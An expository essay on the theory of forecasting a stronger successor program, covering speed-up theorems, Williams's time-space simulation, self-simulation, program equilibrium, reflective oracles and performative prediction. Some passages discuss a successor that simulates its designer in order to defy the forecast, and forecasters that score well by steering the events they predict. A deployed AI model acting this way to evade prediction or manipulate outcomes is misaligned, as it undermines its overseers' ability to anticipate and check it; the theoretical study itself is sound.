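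The best known method can also improve while the successor stays the same. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the theoretical computer science results among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. One is a method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices in n^(2.25+ε) steps, where ε can be any positive number. The schoolbook method takes about n³. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants and ε, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion. The constants may cancel the gain at that size, but for large enough matrices, a forecaster using the new method could in principle beat a successor that uses the schoolbook method.

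No general method finds such replacements. A forecaster can't always confirm even that two programs do the same thing, because a procedure that always could would also solve the halting problem.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, so we can't always define a successor's minimum running time as that of the fastest program with the same outputs. His speed-up theorem holds for any computable amount of speed-up. For example, there is a problem for which every program can be replaced by another that takes at most the logarithm of its time, on all but finitely many inputs. Where the first program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the second takes at most 1,000. The second can be replaced by a faster program in the same way, and so on without end.

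The construction resembles the crossing-off procedure for families that are hard almost everywhere, but it gives programs early on the list far more time to answer than later ones. Most of the work of solving the problem is therefore simulating the early programs. Each program is crossed off at most once, so a solver can store a table of where the first ten were crossed off and never simulate them again, and a table for the first eleven saves even more work.

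Blum's theorem has little practical use for a forecaster, because the problems are artificial and their running times are so enormous that one can keep taking logarithms forever. Blum also proved, in 1971, that no procedure can turn every program for such a problem into a much faster one. Nobody can tell in general whether the construction will eventually cross off a program that has survived so far, so nobody knows which table is right.

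Still, these results mean that the argument against foresight requires a lower bound on the steps taken by every program that gives the same outputs as the successor, not just the successor's own step count.

### Simulating a trillion steps in six million cells

A forecaster can also use much less memory than the successor. A multitape successor that runs for t = 10¹² steps could fill a trillion cells, but Williams's theorem shows that it can be simulated in O(√(t log t)) cells, or about 6.3 million, ignoring constants.

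The simulator divides the run into time blocks of b steps and each tape into blocks of b cells. With b = 6.3 million, a run of 10¹² steps has about 158,000 time blocks. With an extra tape and a constant-factor increase in running time, the simulated machine can be modified so that its heads move from one tape block to another only at the end of a time block.

To compute what happens in time block 90,000, for example, the simulator needs the state and head positions at the end of time block 89,999. It also needs the contents of each tape block that a head is now visiting, as they were when the head last left it. If that was in time block 12,345, the simulator needs the result of that time block too. The computation graph records these dependencies, with one arrow from each time block to every later one that uses its result directly. For a machine with p tapes, each time block has at most 2p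 incoming arrows.

The arrows depend on where the heads go, information the simulator doesn't have in advance. Williams first gives a simpler proof in which the head movements depend only on the length of the input, so the simulator can calculate the arrows. Converting a machine to this form makes it slower by a factor of log t, so the simulation needs about 40 million cells instead of 6.3 million.

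The full proof goes through every possible graph. Each graph specifies whether each head moves one tape block left, one right or not at all at the end of each time block. For three tapes and 158,000 time blocks, the number of possible graphs has over 200,000 digits, but the simulator only has to store one graph at a time. If a graph is wrong, some head will move differently from what it specifies. The simulation of that time block then returns "fail", and so does every block that depends on it.

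The simulator works backwards from the last time block. It identifies the blocks that the last one depends on, then the blocks that those depend on, until it reaches the start of the run. This turns the graph into a tree with the last block at its root. The same block can appear in the tree many times, and the simulator recomputes it each time instead of storing the result. Computing the root's value from the values at the leaves and a function at every other node is called the Tree Evaluation problem, which Stephen Cook and four colleagues introduced in 2012.

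The obvious way to solve the problem is to store unfinished results at every level. With up to 158,000 levels and 6.3 million cells for each, this again takes about a trillion cells. According to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), until a few years ago researchers considered it plausible that no method could use far fewer cells.

In *Tree Evaluation is in Space O(log n · log log n)*, James Cook and Ian Mertz (2024) showed how to reuse the same memory cells at every level of the tree, even while those cells hold unfinished work from the levels above. Their algorithm adds each new value to a cell's existing contents, then cancels out the old contents.

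A small example, using only remainders after division by 7, shows how the cancellation works. A cell holds a leftover 5, and the algorithm can add a child's value of 3 to it. The parent's value is the square of 3, which is 9 and leaves remainder 2. To compute it, the algorithm multiplies the leftover by 1, 2 and 4, adds the 3 each time, and squares the results. The sums are 8, 13 and 23, which leave 1, 6 and 2, and the squares of those leave 1, 1 and 4. These add up to 6, and dividing by the number of multipliers, 3, gives the parent's value of 2.

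Any other leftover would give the same answer. The multipliers add up to 7 and their squares add up to 21. Both sums are divisible by 7, so every term that contains the leftover disappears.

Afterwards, the algorithm subtracts what it added, which restores the leftover data in the cell. *Tree Evaluation Space*, a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that three registers are enough for a tree in which every node has two children. All three start at zero, so the third ends up holding only the root's value.

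The algorithm has to recompute the child's value for each multiplier, and again to subtract it. But each level only has to store its own position in this routine, which takes about log b bits. For 158,000 levels at 23 bits each, that is 3.6 million bits, in addition to the 6.3 million cells for the blocks. Longer blocks would take more cells, and shorter ones would require more bits for storing positions, which is why the best block length is near √(t log t).

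### What the saving costs

The cancellation works only if each node's function is a polynomial of low degree. Williams notes that evaluating this polynomial once, for a block of b steps, takes time exponential in b. If b is 6.3 million and the constant in the exponent is 1, the number of steps would have about 1.9 million digits. *You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that memory can shrink like this, and time can't, because a program can reuse only memory.

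Williams lists as an open question whether a compromise exists that uses somewhat more memory and far less time. He gave a reason to expect difficulty, which is that one direct way of speeding up the polynomials would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula can be made true. But *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic posted algorithms that refute the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore the strong version too. This removes the reason for doubt, but it doesn't provide the faster simulation.

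The theorem also depends on the successor having tapes. In b steps, a tape head can move at most b cells, so each time block needs results from only a few earlier ones. A program with random access to its memory could read b cells written in b different time blocks, and the graph would have too many arrows to store. If the program's pattern of reads and writes is easy to calculate in advance, Williams's method still works, with some extra logarithmic factors. The table gives the known bounds for other machines, ignoring constants.

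| Successor | Cells for t steps | Cells for 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|
| One tape | √t | 1 million |
| Several tapes | √(t log t) | 6.3 million |
| Several two-dimensional tapes | (t log t)^(2/3) | 1.2 billion |
| Several three-dimensional tapes | (t log t)^(3/4) | 16 billion |
| Random access | t/log t | 25 billion |
| Several tapes and coin flips | t/√(log t) | 158 billion |

The one-tape bound dates from 1968. In the talk abstract *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, Williams (2026) announced joint work with Danil Sibgatullin that goes beyond multitape machines.

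Coin flips cause trouble because the Cook–Mertz algorithm recomputes each block many times and would need the same flips every time. Storing all of them could take t cells. The bound in the last row comes from *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time*, which uses the technique behind the October algorithms. The method counts exactly how many sequences of flips make the program answer yes, so it gives an exact probability. (Most real programs get their random numbers from a deterministic generator with a short seed. If such a program runs on tapes, Williams's theorem covers it.)

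A designer might also ask whether any sequence of flips would make the successor do a particular thing. Trying every sequence takes 2^t runs. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) proves Richard Lipton's conjecture that a multitape machine can find the answer in O(2^(εt)) steps for any positive ε. This is much faster, but the time still grows too quickly for long runs to be practical.

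### Attempts to remove the logarithm

For machines with several tapes, the memory bound would fall from √(t log t) to √t if Tree Evaluation needed only logarithmic memory. For a run of 10¹² steps, the bound would fall from 6.3 million cells to one million.

Nye (2025), in *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* claimed to reach √t in a different way. The logarithm comes from storing about log b bits for each level of a very tall tree, and Nye proposed rearranging the tree so that the simulator only had to track a few levels at once. According to *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]*, a page that tracks the problem, Nye withdrew the preprint in January 2026 after acknowledging an error in this step. Asadi and Cleve (2026) also withdrew their result, in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*, because they had miscalculated the degree of the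 polynomials.

*Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* reduces the memory needed to O(√t) ordinary cells, but only if the simulator can also use a second, larger memory that is full of other data. The simulator may change that data but must restore it by the end. In November 2026, *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines* still cited √(t log t) as the bound for ordinary memory.

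No known result rules out a much better simulation. Applying Williams's method again inside each time block doesn't directly give one, because the Cook–Mertz algorithm needs the block's polynomial, and simulating the block's steps doesn't provide it. A simulation that used t^ε cells for every positive ε would settle one of the field's main open questions, by showing that some problems solvable in polynomial memory can't be solved in polynomial time.

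### When a smaller memory is enough

Williams's theorem reduces the memory a forecaster needs only when the successor uses more than about √(t log t) cells, where t is the number of steps it runs. For a multitape successor that runs for 10¹² steps, this threshold is about 6.3 million cells. If the successor fills 10 billion cells, the theorem reduces the memory needed to simulate it to about 6.3 million, but if it fills only a million, direct simulation already needs less than that.

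The theorem doesn't contradict Pérez-Acle's result that a checker with much less memory than the programs it checks must get some of them wrong, because the theorem's memory bound, √(t log t), grows with the number of steps t. A program with m bits of memory can run for about 2^m steps before it halts or repeats itself, and for a run that long the bound is far more than m. A designer with a small memory can therefore forecast a large successor correctly if the run is short enough, but with the known method the forecast would finish long after the successor did.

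## Can a program simulate itself and finish early?

A universal machine can simulate any program, including itself. A designer that is a program might simulate itself to find out what it is about to do. It needs its own code, which is easy to get, and enough time to run it, which is harder.

### How a program gets its own code

A program can't simulate itself by the obvious method of storing its own code inside itself as text, because a program is always longer than any text it contains. Sipser points out in the MIT lecture *Recursion Theorem and Logic* that the stored copy would need its own copy inside it, and so on, which would make the program infinitely long.

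The solution is to store only part of the program and rebuild the rest from it. Sipser shows that this works even in English, with an instruction much like this one:

> Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole line, quotation marks included. The line has only 22 words, and no part of it refers to the whole. In Python, the same trick takes two lines:

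```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which is exactly these two lines. *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) mentions an 80-character self-printing program in C.

A self-printing Turing machine has two parts, A and B. Part A stores the code of B as text and writes it on the tape. Part B reads whatever text is on the tape, works out the code of a machine that would print that text, and adds this code in front. That machine is A, so the tape ends up with the code of A followed by the code of B. B doesn't need to contain A's code because it works that code out from the text. If B has 500 symbols and A needs 100 besides its copy of B, the whole machine has 1,100 symbols.

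One can add a third part that uses the code. Part A then stores the text of the other two parts, B rebuilds A, and the third part starts work with the complete code on the tape. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program with code e that returns Q(x, e) on every input x, so one can write a program as if it received its own code as an extra input. The program C in the earlier argument, which printed the opposite of a predictor's answer about it, can get its code this way. The number of steps needed to rebuild the code depends on the code's length, not on how long the program runs afterwards.

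### Counting the steps

One of Fenner's exercises is to work out what a program R does if its only instruction is to run R on the same input. R rebuilds its code and starts to simulate itself. The simulated R does the same, as does each R simulated inside it, so R never halts.

A program that simulates its own entire run step by step never halts. Suppose it halted after T steps. Simulating all T steps would take at least T steps, and starting the simulation would take at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. Another of Fenner's programs simulates itself on the empty input, then accepts if the simulated copy rejects and rejects if the copy accepts. This program never halts either, so it never gets an answer to reverse and there is no contradiction.

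A program can stop simulating itself early, but then the simulation covers only the beginning of its run. Suppose a program runs for 1,000 steps, uses the first 40 to rebuild its code, and needs 20 steps to simulate each step. The remaining 960 steps are enough to simulate its first 48. Of those 48 steps, 40 go to rebuilding the code and 8 to the simulation, which is too few to complete one simulated step. The result therefore shows almost nothing except that the program began by rebuilding its code.

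Giving the program more time doesn't help much. In a run of a trillion steps, it could simulate its first 50 billion, in which the simulated copy simulates its own first 2.5 billion. Each further copy gets about a twentieth as many steps as the one above it, and the eighth copy has fewer than the 40 steps it needs to rebuild its code.

Some programs can still forecast their own output correctly and early by using a shortcut instead of simulating every step. Suppose a program counts to a billion and then prints "done". It could begin with a routine that reads the program's code, recognises the counting loop and reports within a few thousand steps what the program will print.

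### Wolpert's computer in its own universe

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, asks whether people could be living in a simulation that they are running themselves. He answers with lemmas about a computer that simulates itself and everything around it.

A universe, in Wolpert's sense, consists of a computer whose memory can grow and an environment with finitely many states. Time passes in steps. If the environment starts in state w₀ and the computer in state n₀, a function g gives their states after t steps: g(t, w₀, n₀) = (wₜ, nₜ). One universe simulates another if, for every starting state of the other universe and every time Δt, the first universe can be started so that its computer halts at some time τ with the other universe's complete state at time Δt in its memory. Halting means that the memory stays the same after τ.

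The self-simulation lemma assumes that g is computable and that the computer can run any program on data from its environment. Then for every Δt, there is a program that, whatever state the environment started in, halts with the complete state of its own universe at time Δt, including the computer's own memory.

The proof uses the recursion theorem. Suppose Δt is 1,000. The state of the universe at step 1,000 is a computable function of w₀ and the program in the computer. The theorem implies that there is a program e that takes w₀ as input and computes this function with e itself as the program. So a computer that starts with e outputs the state that the universe reaches at step 1,000.

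This doesn't conflict with the step count above, because e only has to cover its first 1,000 steps and can take much longer to do it. In fact it must take longer. Wolpert proves that if the environment has more than one possible state, a computer that simulates its own universe up to time Δt always finishes after Δt.

To prove this, suppose the computer had finished by step 1,000. Its memory no longer changes, so it already holds the complete state of the universe at that step, which consists of the environment and that same memory. If the memory contains 5,000 bits and the environment takes another 100 to describe, the memory would have to fit 5,100 bits into 5,000. The same contradiction arises for any finite memory.

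The argument depends on writing out the whole state in an encoding that always makes a pair longer than its second part, so it doesn't cover forecasts of a single property. For example, a computer can halt at step 50 with a 1 in its first memory cell, where the 1 means "this cell will hold a 1 at step 1,000". The forecast is 950 steps early and correct, since a halted computer doesn't change. The lemma also doesn't establish how long the delay must be. Wolpert leaves open how the finishing time of the fastest self-simulation compares with Δt.

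### Idling first and calculating later

Some programs satisfy the self-simulation lemma in ways that Wolpert calls cheating. In the crudest case, a blank computer waits until Δt and then copies the state of the environment. Shielding the computer from the environment once it has read w₀ prevents this.

But a shielded computer can still wait before it calculates. Its memory holds the number 1,000, the starting state w₀ and a counter, and for the first 1,000 steps only the counter changes. At step 1,000 the memory therefore contains the number 1,000, w₀ and a counter reading 1,000. The computer then records its internal state at that step and uses a copy of w₀ to calculate the state of the environment at the same step. When it finishes, its memory holds the complete state of the universe at step 1,000, including what the memory itself held then.

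There is no regress, because at step 1,000 the computer had not started to simulate anything. But idling doesn't reduce the work of simulating the environment. If each step of the environment takes 20 steps to simulate, the computer finishes at about step 21,000.

The computer can also work the whole time, in what Wolpert calls nested self-simulation. Suppose it has read w₀ by step 10, simulating each step of the environment takes 2 steps, and copying takes no time. By step 30, it has worked out the environment's state at step 10. It has also kept a record of its own memory and internal state at step 10, so it now holds the complete state of the universe at that step. It then simulates the environment from step 10 to step 30, which takes until step 70, and from step 30 to step 70, which takes until step 150.

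Each time the computer finishes a round, it has the state of the universe at the moment it finished the previous one. The delay doubles from 20 steps to 40 and then 80, and the method skips the times in between. With a shortcut for the environment, the delay could stay small, but the computer would still only be reconstructing its own past.

### Cutting the regress

A program that simulates itself halts if every level gets an easier input. Fenner describes a program that computes the factorial of n by running itself on n − 1 and multiplying the result by n. It returns 1 when n is 0, so the factorial of 5 takes five nested runs. But if each level takes 20 steps to simulate one step of the next, one step at the innermost level takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, steps at the outermost.

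When the inputs to a program's nested simulations never get easier, the program can stop simulating at random. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) applies this method to two programs that simulate each other. They play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can either take $1 (defect) or give the other player $3 (cooperate). Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A player could submit a program that simulates the other one and copies its choice, but if both players do this, neither program ever halts.

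Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs face each other, they halt with probability 1, because eventually a simulated program cooperates without simulating anything. Each program above it in the chain of simulations copies that choice, so both original programs cooperate.

The chance of at least n nested simulations is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the average number is (1 − e)/e. For e = 0.1, the average is 9 simulations, or 10 program runs (1/e) including the outermost one, and about 0.5% of games need 50 simulations or more.

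These numbers count runs, not steps. Suppose that each program does s steps of its own work and that each level slows the next by a factor c. A step n levels down then costs cⁿ steps, and the expected total is

s × (1 + c(1 − e) + c²(1 − e)² + …) = s / (1 − c(1 − e)).

The sum is finite only if c(1 − e) is below 1. For e = 0.1, c must be less than about 1.11.

| Slowdown per level, c | Expected steps when e = 0.1 |
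|---|---|
| 1 | 10s |
| 1.05 | 18s |
| 1.1 | 100s |
| 1.2 | infinite |

Even in the last row, the programs still halt with probability 1, but their average running time is infinite because the rare deep runs take so long. With an overhead of 20, e would have to be above 0.95 to keep the average finite, so the program would simulate its opponent less than one time in twenty. Running the other program's code directly at every level is much better because it avoids the repeated slowdown.

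In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could detect that two such programs will keep calling each other until one stops. It could then draw the number of levels at random instead of running them. Since every level copies "cooperate", it could even return that answer without drawing a number.

With three players, random stopping can fail. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if each program simulates both of the others, the simulations multiply. For e = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the whole process has only a 1 in 9 chance of ever ending.

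One solution is to let all the programs read the same random numbers, which fix the depth in advance. With three programs, a program at depth 9 simulates all three, including itself, at depths 0 to 8, so the process always halts. It can still be slow, because each program repeats the work of the levels below it. Running one program at depth 9 takes 262,144 program runs in total, but only 28 of them are different, so a simulator that stored its results could skip the rest.

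A simulation can also halt without being informative. If two programs did the opposite of what they saw, instead of copying it, the outermost choice would depend on whether the number of levels was even or odd. For e = 0.1, that number is even 53% of the time, so simulating such an opponent predicts its choice hardly better than flipping a coin.

Two programs can also avoid nested simulation by searching for proofs. Suppose two copies of a program play each other, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other cooperates, and otherwise defects. A proof that one cooperates would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of cooperation exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

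In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld credits Andrew Critch with a version that only tries proofs up to a fixed length. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-searching program and the one that stops at random also cooperate with each other. The drawback of proof search is that it requires proving things about the other program's code, which Cooper and colleagues warn may be impossible for a large neural network.

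### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that doesn't need levels. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers a program's questions in a single step. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M print 1 with probability greater than p?", where M can flip coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random with any odds.

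A program can ask an oracle whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would print 1 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently, provided that the programs in question halt with probability 1.

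No ordinary program can replace this oracle for every question. If one could, a second program could contain a copy of it, as C contains its predictor. The second program could then estimate how often the copy would answer yes about the second program, and do the opposite of the more common answer.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles that are computable in the limit, which means a program can keep improving its estimates of the oracle's answers so that they approach the right ones. But the program can't in general tell how close its latest estimate is, so a designer with a deadline has no guarantee that the estimate will be accurate in time.

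A finite list of questions is easier to handle if the programs involved call the oracle only about questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n such questions into a game with n(2B + 1) players, where B is the most times any of the programs calls the oracle. Any Nash equilibrium of the game (a choice of strategies that no player can improve on alone) gives consistent odds for the oracle's answers. For example, ten questions about programs that call the oracle up to three times each become a game with 70 players.

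Setting up the game requires knowing how likely each program is to print 1 given each possible sequence of answers from the oracle. Three yes-or-no answers make eight possible sequences, so without a shortcut one may have to run each program eight times before finding the equilibrium. The method resolves the circularity, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to work out the programs' own steps.

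### Forecasting a different, stronger program

Wolpert's delay doesn't apply to a designer forecasting a successor that is a separate program. The length argument works only because the computer has to write down its own memory too, whereas a designer outside the successor only has to write down the successor's state. Wolpert's definition allows one universe to simulate another in fewer steps than the other takes. If a designer can't forecast its successor early, there must be another reason, such as the lack of a shortcut.

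This argument doesn't depend on how strong the successor is. Even a weak program faces the delay if it has to describe its own memory in full. A designer doesn't face this delay when forecasting a far stronger program that ignores the designer, or a copy of itself working on a different task. Simulating the copy may be slow, but it leads to a regress only if the copy starts simulating too.

The delay can return if the designer and the successor share a world. To write down the complete state of that world at step 1,000, the designer has to include its own memory at step 1,000. It could keep its own part simple, as Wolpert's idle computer does, for example by only counting until that step. But a designer rarely needs the complete state, and the length argument doesn't rule out an early forecast of what the successor will do.

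The overhead calculation also applies to a chain of successors. If a designer simulates a successor that is simulating its own successor, and so on for three generations, with an overhead of 20 at each level, then each step of the last program takes the designer 8,000 steps. If each program goes on to simulate another with probability 1 − e, the designer's expected running time is finite only if c(1 − e) is below 1, the same condition as before.

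The regress returns if the designer and the successor simulate each other. Fenner proves a double recursion theorem, which shows that two programs can each have access to their own code and the other's. Suppose the designer simulates the successor's whole run, and the successor simulates the designer's. If both halted, each would have taken at least one step more than the other, which is impossible. The contradiction remains even if the successor gets a thousand times as many steps. Fallenstein and colleagues quote a similar observation by the game theorist Ken Binmore, that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

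The designer and the successor cannot both fully simulate each other. For example, if the designer only scans the successor's code for 1,000 steps and then decides whether to switch it on, a successor that needs 20 steps to simulate each of the designer's steps can simulate the whole decision in about 20,000 steps.

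## What if the successor can work out the forecast?

With an overhead of 20, a successor that runs for a million steps can simulate its designer's 1,000-step forecast in 2% of those steps. The designer can't fully simulate the successor, because that would take 20 million steps at the same overhead.

The program C, which printed the opposite of a predictor's answer, needed only a copy of the predictor and enough time to run it. A stronger successor has enough time, and it may also have the forecaster's code, especially if the forecaster wrote the successor. Whether the successor then behaves like C depends on whether it gains anything by making the forecast false, as a program that plays poker often does.

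### Scriven's argument

Philosophers discussed this problem in the 1960s, mostly with people in place of programs. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that some choices are impossible to predict even if physics determines them. He called a chooser "contrapredictive" if the chooser values proving a prediction wrong more than any difference between the options. Suppose two options are worth 10 and 7, and proving the prediction wrong adds 4. If the predictor expects the first option, the chooser gets 10 by taking it and 11 by switching. If proving the prediction wrong added only 2, switching would bring 9, and the chooser would do as predicted.

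Now suppose the chooser has all the data the predictor uses, and enough time to work out what they imply. If the data imply that the chooser will take the first option, the chooser works this out and takes the second. So the data imply either a false prediction or none at all. The predictor can't fix this by reversing its answer at the last moment, because the chooser can work out the reversal too.

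A predictor is always wrong about a chooser who works out the prediction and does the opposite. If the chooser tossed a coin instead, the predictor would still be right half the time.

A pollster whose forecast would change an election can keep it secret, but secrecy doesn't help against Scriven's chooser, who can work out the prediction without hearing it. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven wrote. He thought the argument applied to computers too, since it is easy to program one to defy predictions and to give it the predictor's data.

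### Do both sides have time to finish?

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their computations. They called this the Compatibility Premise. The predictor needs enough time to work out what the chooser will do, because otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The chooser needs enough time to work out the prediction. But the time each needs depends on how much the other uses, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to accept that both can finish.

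Suppose a successor has 1,000,000 steps to choose left or right. It simulates the designer and does the opposite of what the designer forecasts, but if it runs out of steps, it goes left. The designer makes its forecast by simulating the successor, but if the designer runs out of steps, it guesses. Each side takes 20 steps to simulate one step of the other.

| Designer's budget | Successor's steps that the designer simulates | Designer's steps that the successor simulates | Result |
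|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 2,000 | all 40,000 | The designer guesses, and the successor does the opposite |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | The designer guesses, and the successor goes left |
| 21,000,000 | all 1,000,000 | 50,000 | The designer correctly forecasts "left" |

Two programs can't both fully simulate each other, so the predictor and the chooser can't both finish, however many steps each is allowed. Lewis and Richardson accept that a predictor with enough steps can predict any given chooser, and that a chooser with enough steps can avoid being predicted by any given predictor. That doesn't mean both can have enough steps when they face each other.

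The designer in the middle row could do better by reading the successor's code instead of simulating it. The code shows that the successor can simulate at most 50,000 of the designer's steps and goes left if it runs out of time. A designer that waits until step 50,001 and then prints "left" will therefore be right, and will take about a twentieth as many steps as the successor. A cleverer successor might recognise the waiting loop and skip it, so the forecast's success depends on how long the successor needs to find it out by any method, not on how long the designer took to make it.

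Scriven could instead assume a chooser with no deadline, who puts off the choice until the calculation is finished. No finite budget would be enough to predict such a chooser. Lewis and Richardson objected that the predictor could then be unlimited too, and both would calculate forever. They didn't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Lewis and Richardson's reply defeats Scriven's conclusion, because it leaves no reason to believe in a chooser that nobody could predict. It is less reassuring for a designer, because they grant that for every predictor there is some chooser it can't predict, and a designer's successor usually has the larger computing budget. Some other predictor could forecast the successor, but the designer may not have enough computing steps to run that predictor.

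### Every predictor fails on some sequence

A designer might try to forecast a successor from its past behaviour instead of its code. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers a predictor that predicts each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones from the symbols before it. The predictor learns to predict the sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. Legg gives it unlimited time and memory, and sets no limit on how long it can observe the sequence.

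Even so, for every predictor that is a program, another program prints a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every position. The second program runs the predictor on the symbols so far and prints the opposite of its prediction. For example, suppose a predictor starts with 0 and afterwards always predicts that the last symbol will repeat. The second program then prints 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong, although a predictor that predicted alternating symbols would soon be right every time.

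Every predictor fails on some sequence, but no computable sequence defeats every predictor, because one can predict it by running the program that generates it. A randomized predictor does little better than a deterministic one, because the generating program can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to predict and print that one. The predictor is then right at most about half the time.

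Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that prints it. The sequence that a predictor fails on is only slightly more complex than the predictor itself, because its program consists of the predictor and a few extra lines. If those lines take 50 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

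A predictor with complexity only slightly above n is also enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print endless sequences. The predictor stores h. After seeing k symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 symbols. It then finds the first program whose output matches the k symbols seen, and predicts that program's next symbol. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs print k + 1 symbols, and only those that print the right sequence still match. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. But the predictor has to run about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs, and no general method can find h.

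Since complexity here means code length, these results don't directly show how many steps a forecast takes. Legg also describes a short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some n onward, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. It runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. After 20 symbols, it runs about 2 million programs for a total of over 4 trillion steps to predict a symbol that the original program may have printed within 2 million steps. A designer who wants to forecast a practical successor from its past outputs may therefore need far more time than the successor, but not necessarily a longer program.

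### Forecasts that come true after publication

A forecast can change what people do and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani showed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon showed it for elections the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the result with a function R that gives the outcome for each published forecast. A forecast p is correct if it is a fixed point of R, meaning R(p) = p.

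Suppose a candidate gets 60% of the vote if the published forecast is 50%, and loses half a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If the forecast is p%, the candidate's share is then R(p) = 60 − 0.5(p − 50). If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 55%. The pollster can find the correct forecast by solving p = 60 − 0.5(p − 50), which gives about 56.7%. Voters still react to that forecast, and after they do, the candidate gets the share it predicted.

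Such a forecast always exists if R is continuous (has no jumps). The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the outcome must equal it at some point.

Finding the fixed point can be difficult. A pollster who publishes each outcome as the next forecast gets 60, 55, 57.5, 56.25 and so on, which approaches the fixed point. But if the candidate lost 1.5 points for every extra point in the forecast, the fixed point would be 54%, and the same procedure would give 60, 45, 67.5 and 33.75, moving further from it each time. Solving the equation works in both cases, but the pollster has to know R to do it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone finding it.

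Scriven objected that reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose the candidate gets 55% if the forecast is 50% or less, but only 45% if it is higher, because some supporters desert an expected winner. No published forecast is then correct. Similarly, no yes-or-no forecast can be correct for a successor that always does the opposite, because there is no forecast between yes and no. If the successor instead reacted smoothly to a forecast probability p of yes, and said yes with probability 1 − p, a forecast of 50% would be correct but would tell the designer very little.

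*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can cope with jumps by choosing its forecasts at random. In one example, an event's probability is one point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster that announces 50% half the time and very slightly more the other half is right on average. The event then happens about half the time, so these forecasts have the largest possible average error. Had the forecaster always announced 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time.

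A forecaster whose forecasts influence events can score well by making those events easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers scoring rules that reward honest probabilities when forecasts have no influence. It proves that when forecasts do have influence, each of these rules can give an incorrect forecast a higher score than the only correct one.

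Influence also makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. In a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), the true probability moves part of the way toward the forecast. If an event's probability starts at 30% and moves nine tenths of the way toward a forecast of 80%, it ends up at 75%, and the forecaster appears to have been only 5 points off.

### A stronger agent with reason to conform

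Sometimes a stronger program does better if a weaker one can predict it. The standard example is based on Newcomb's problem, which *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) traces to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

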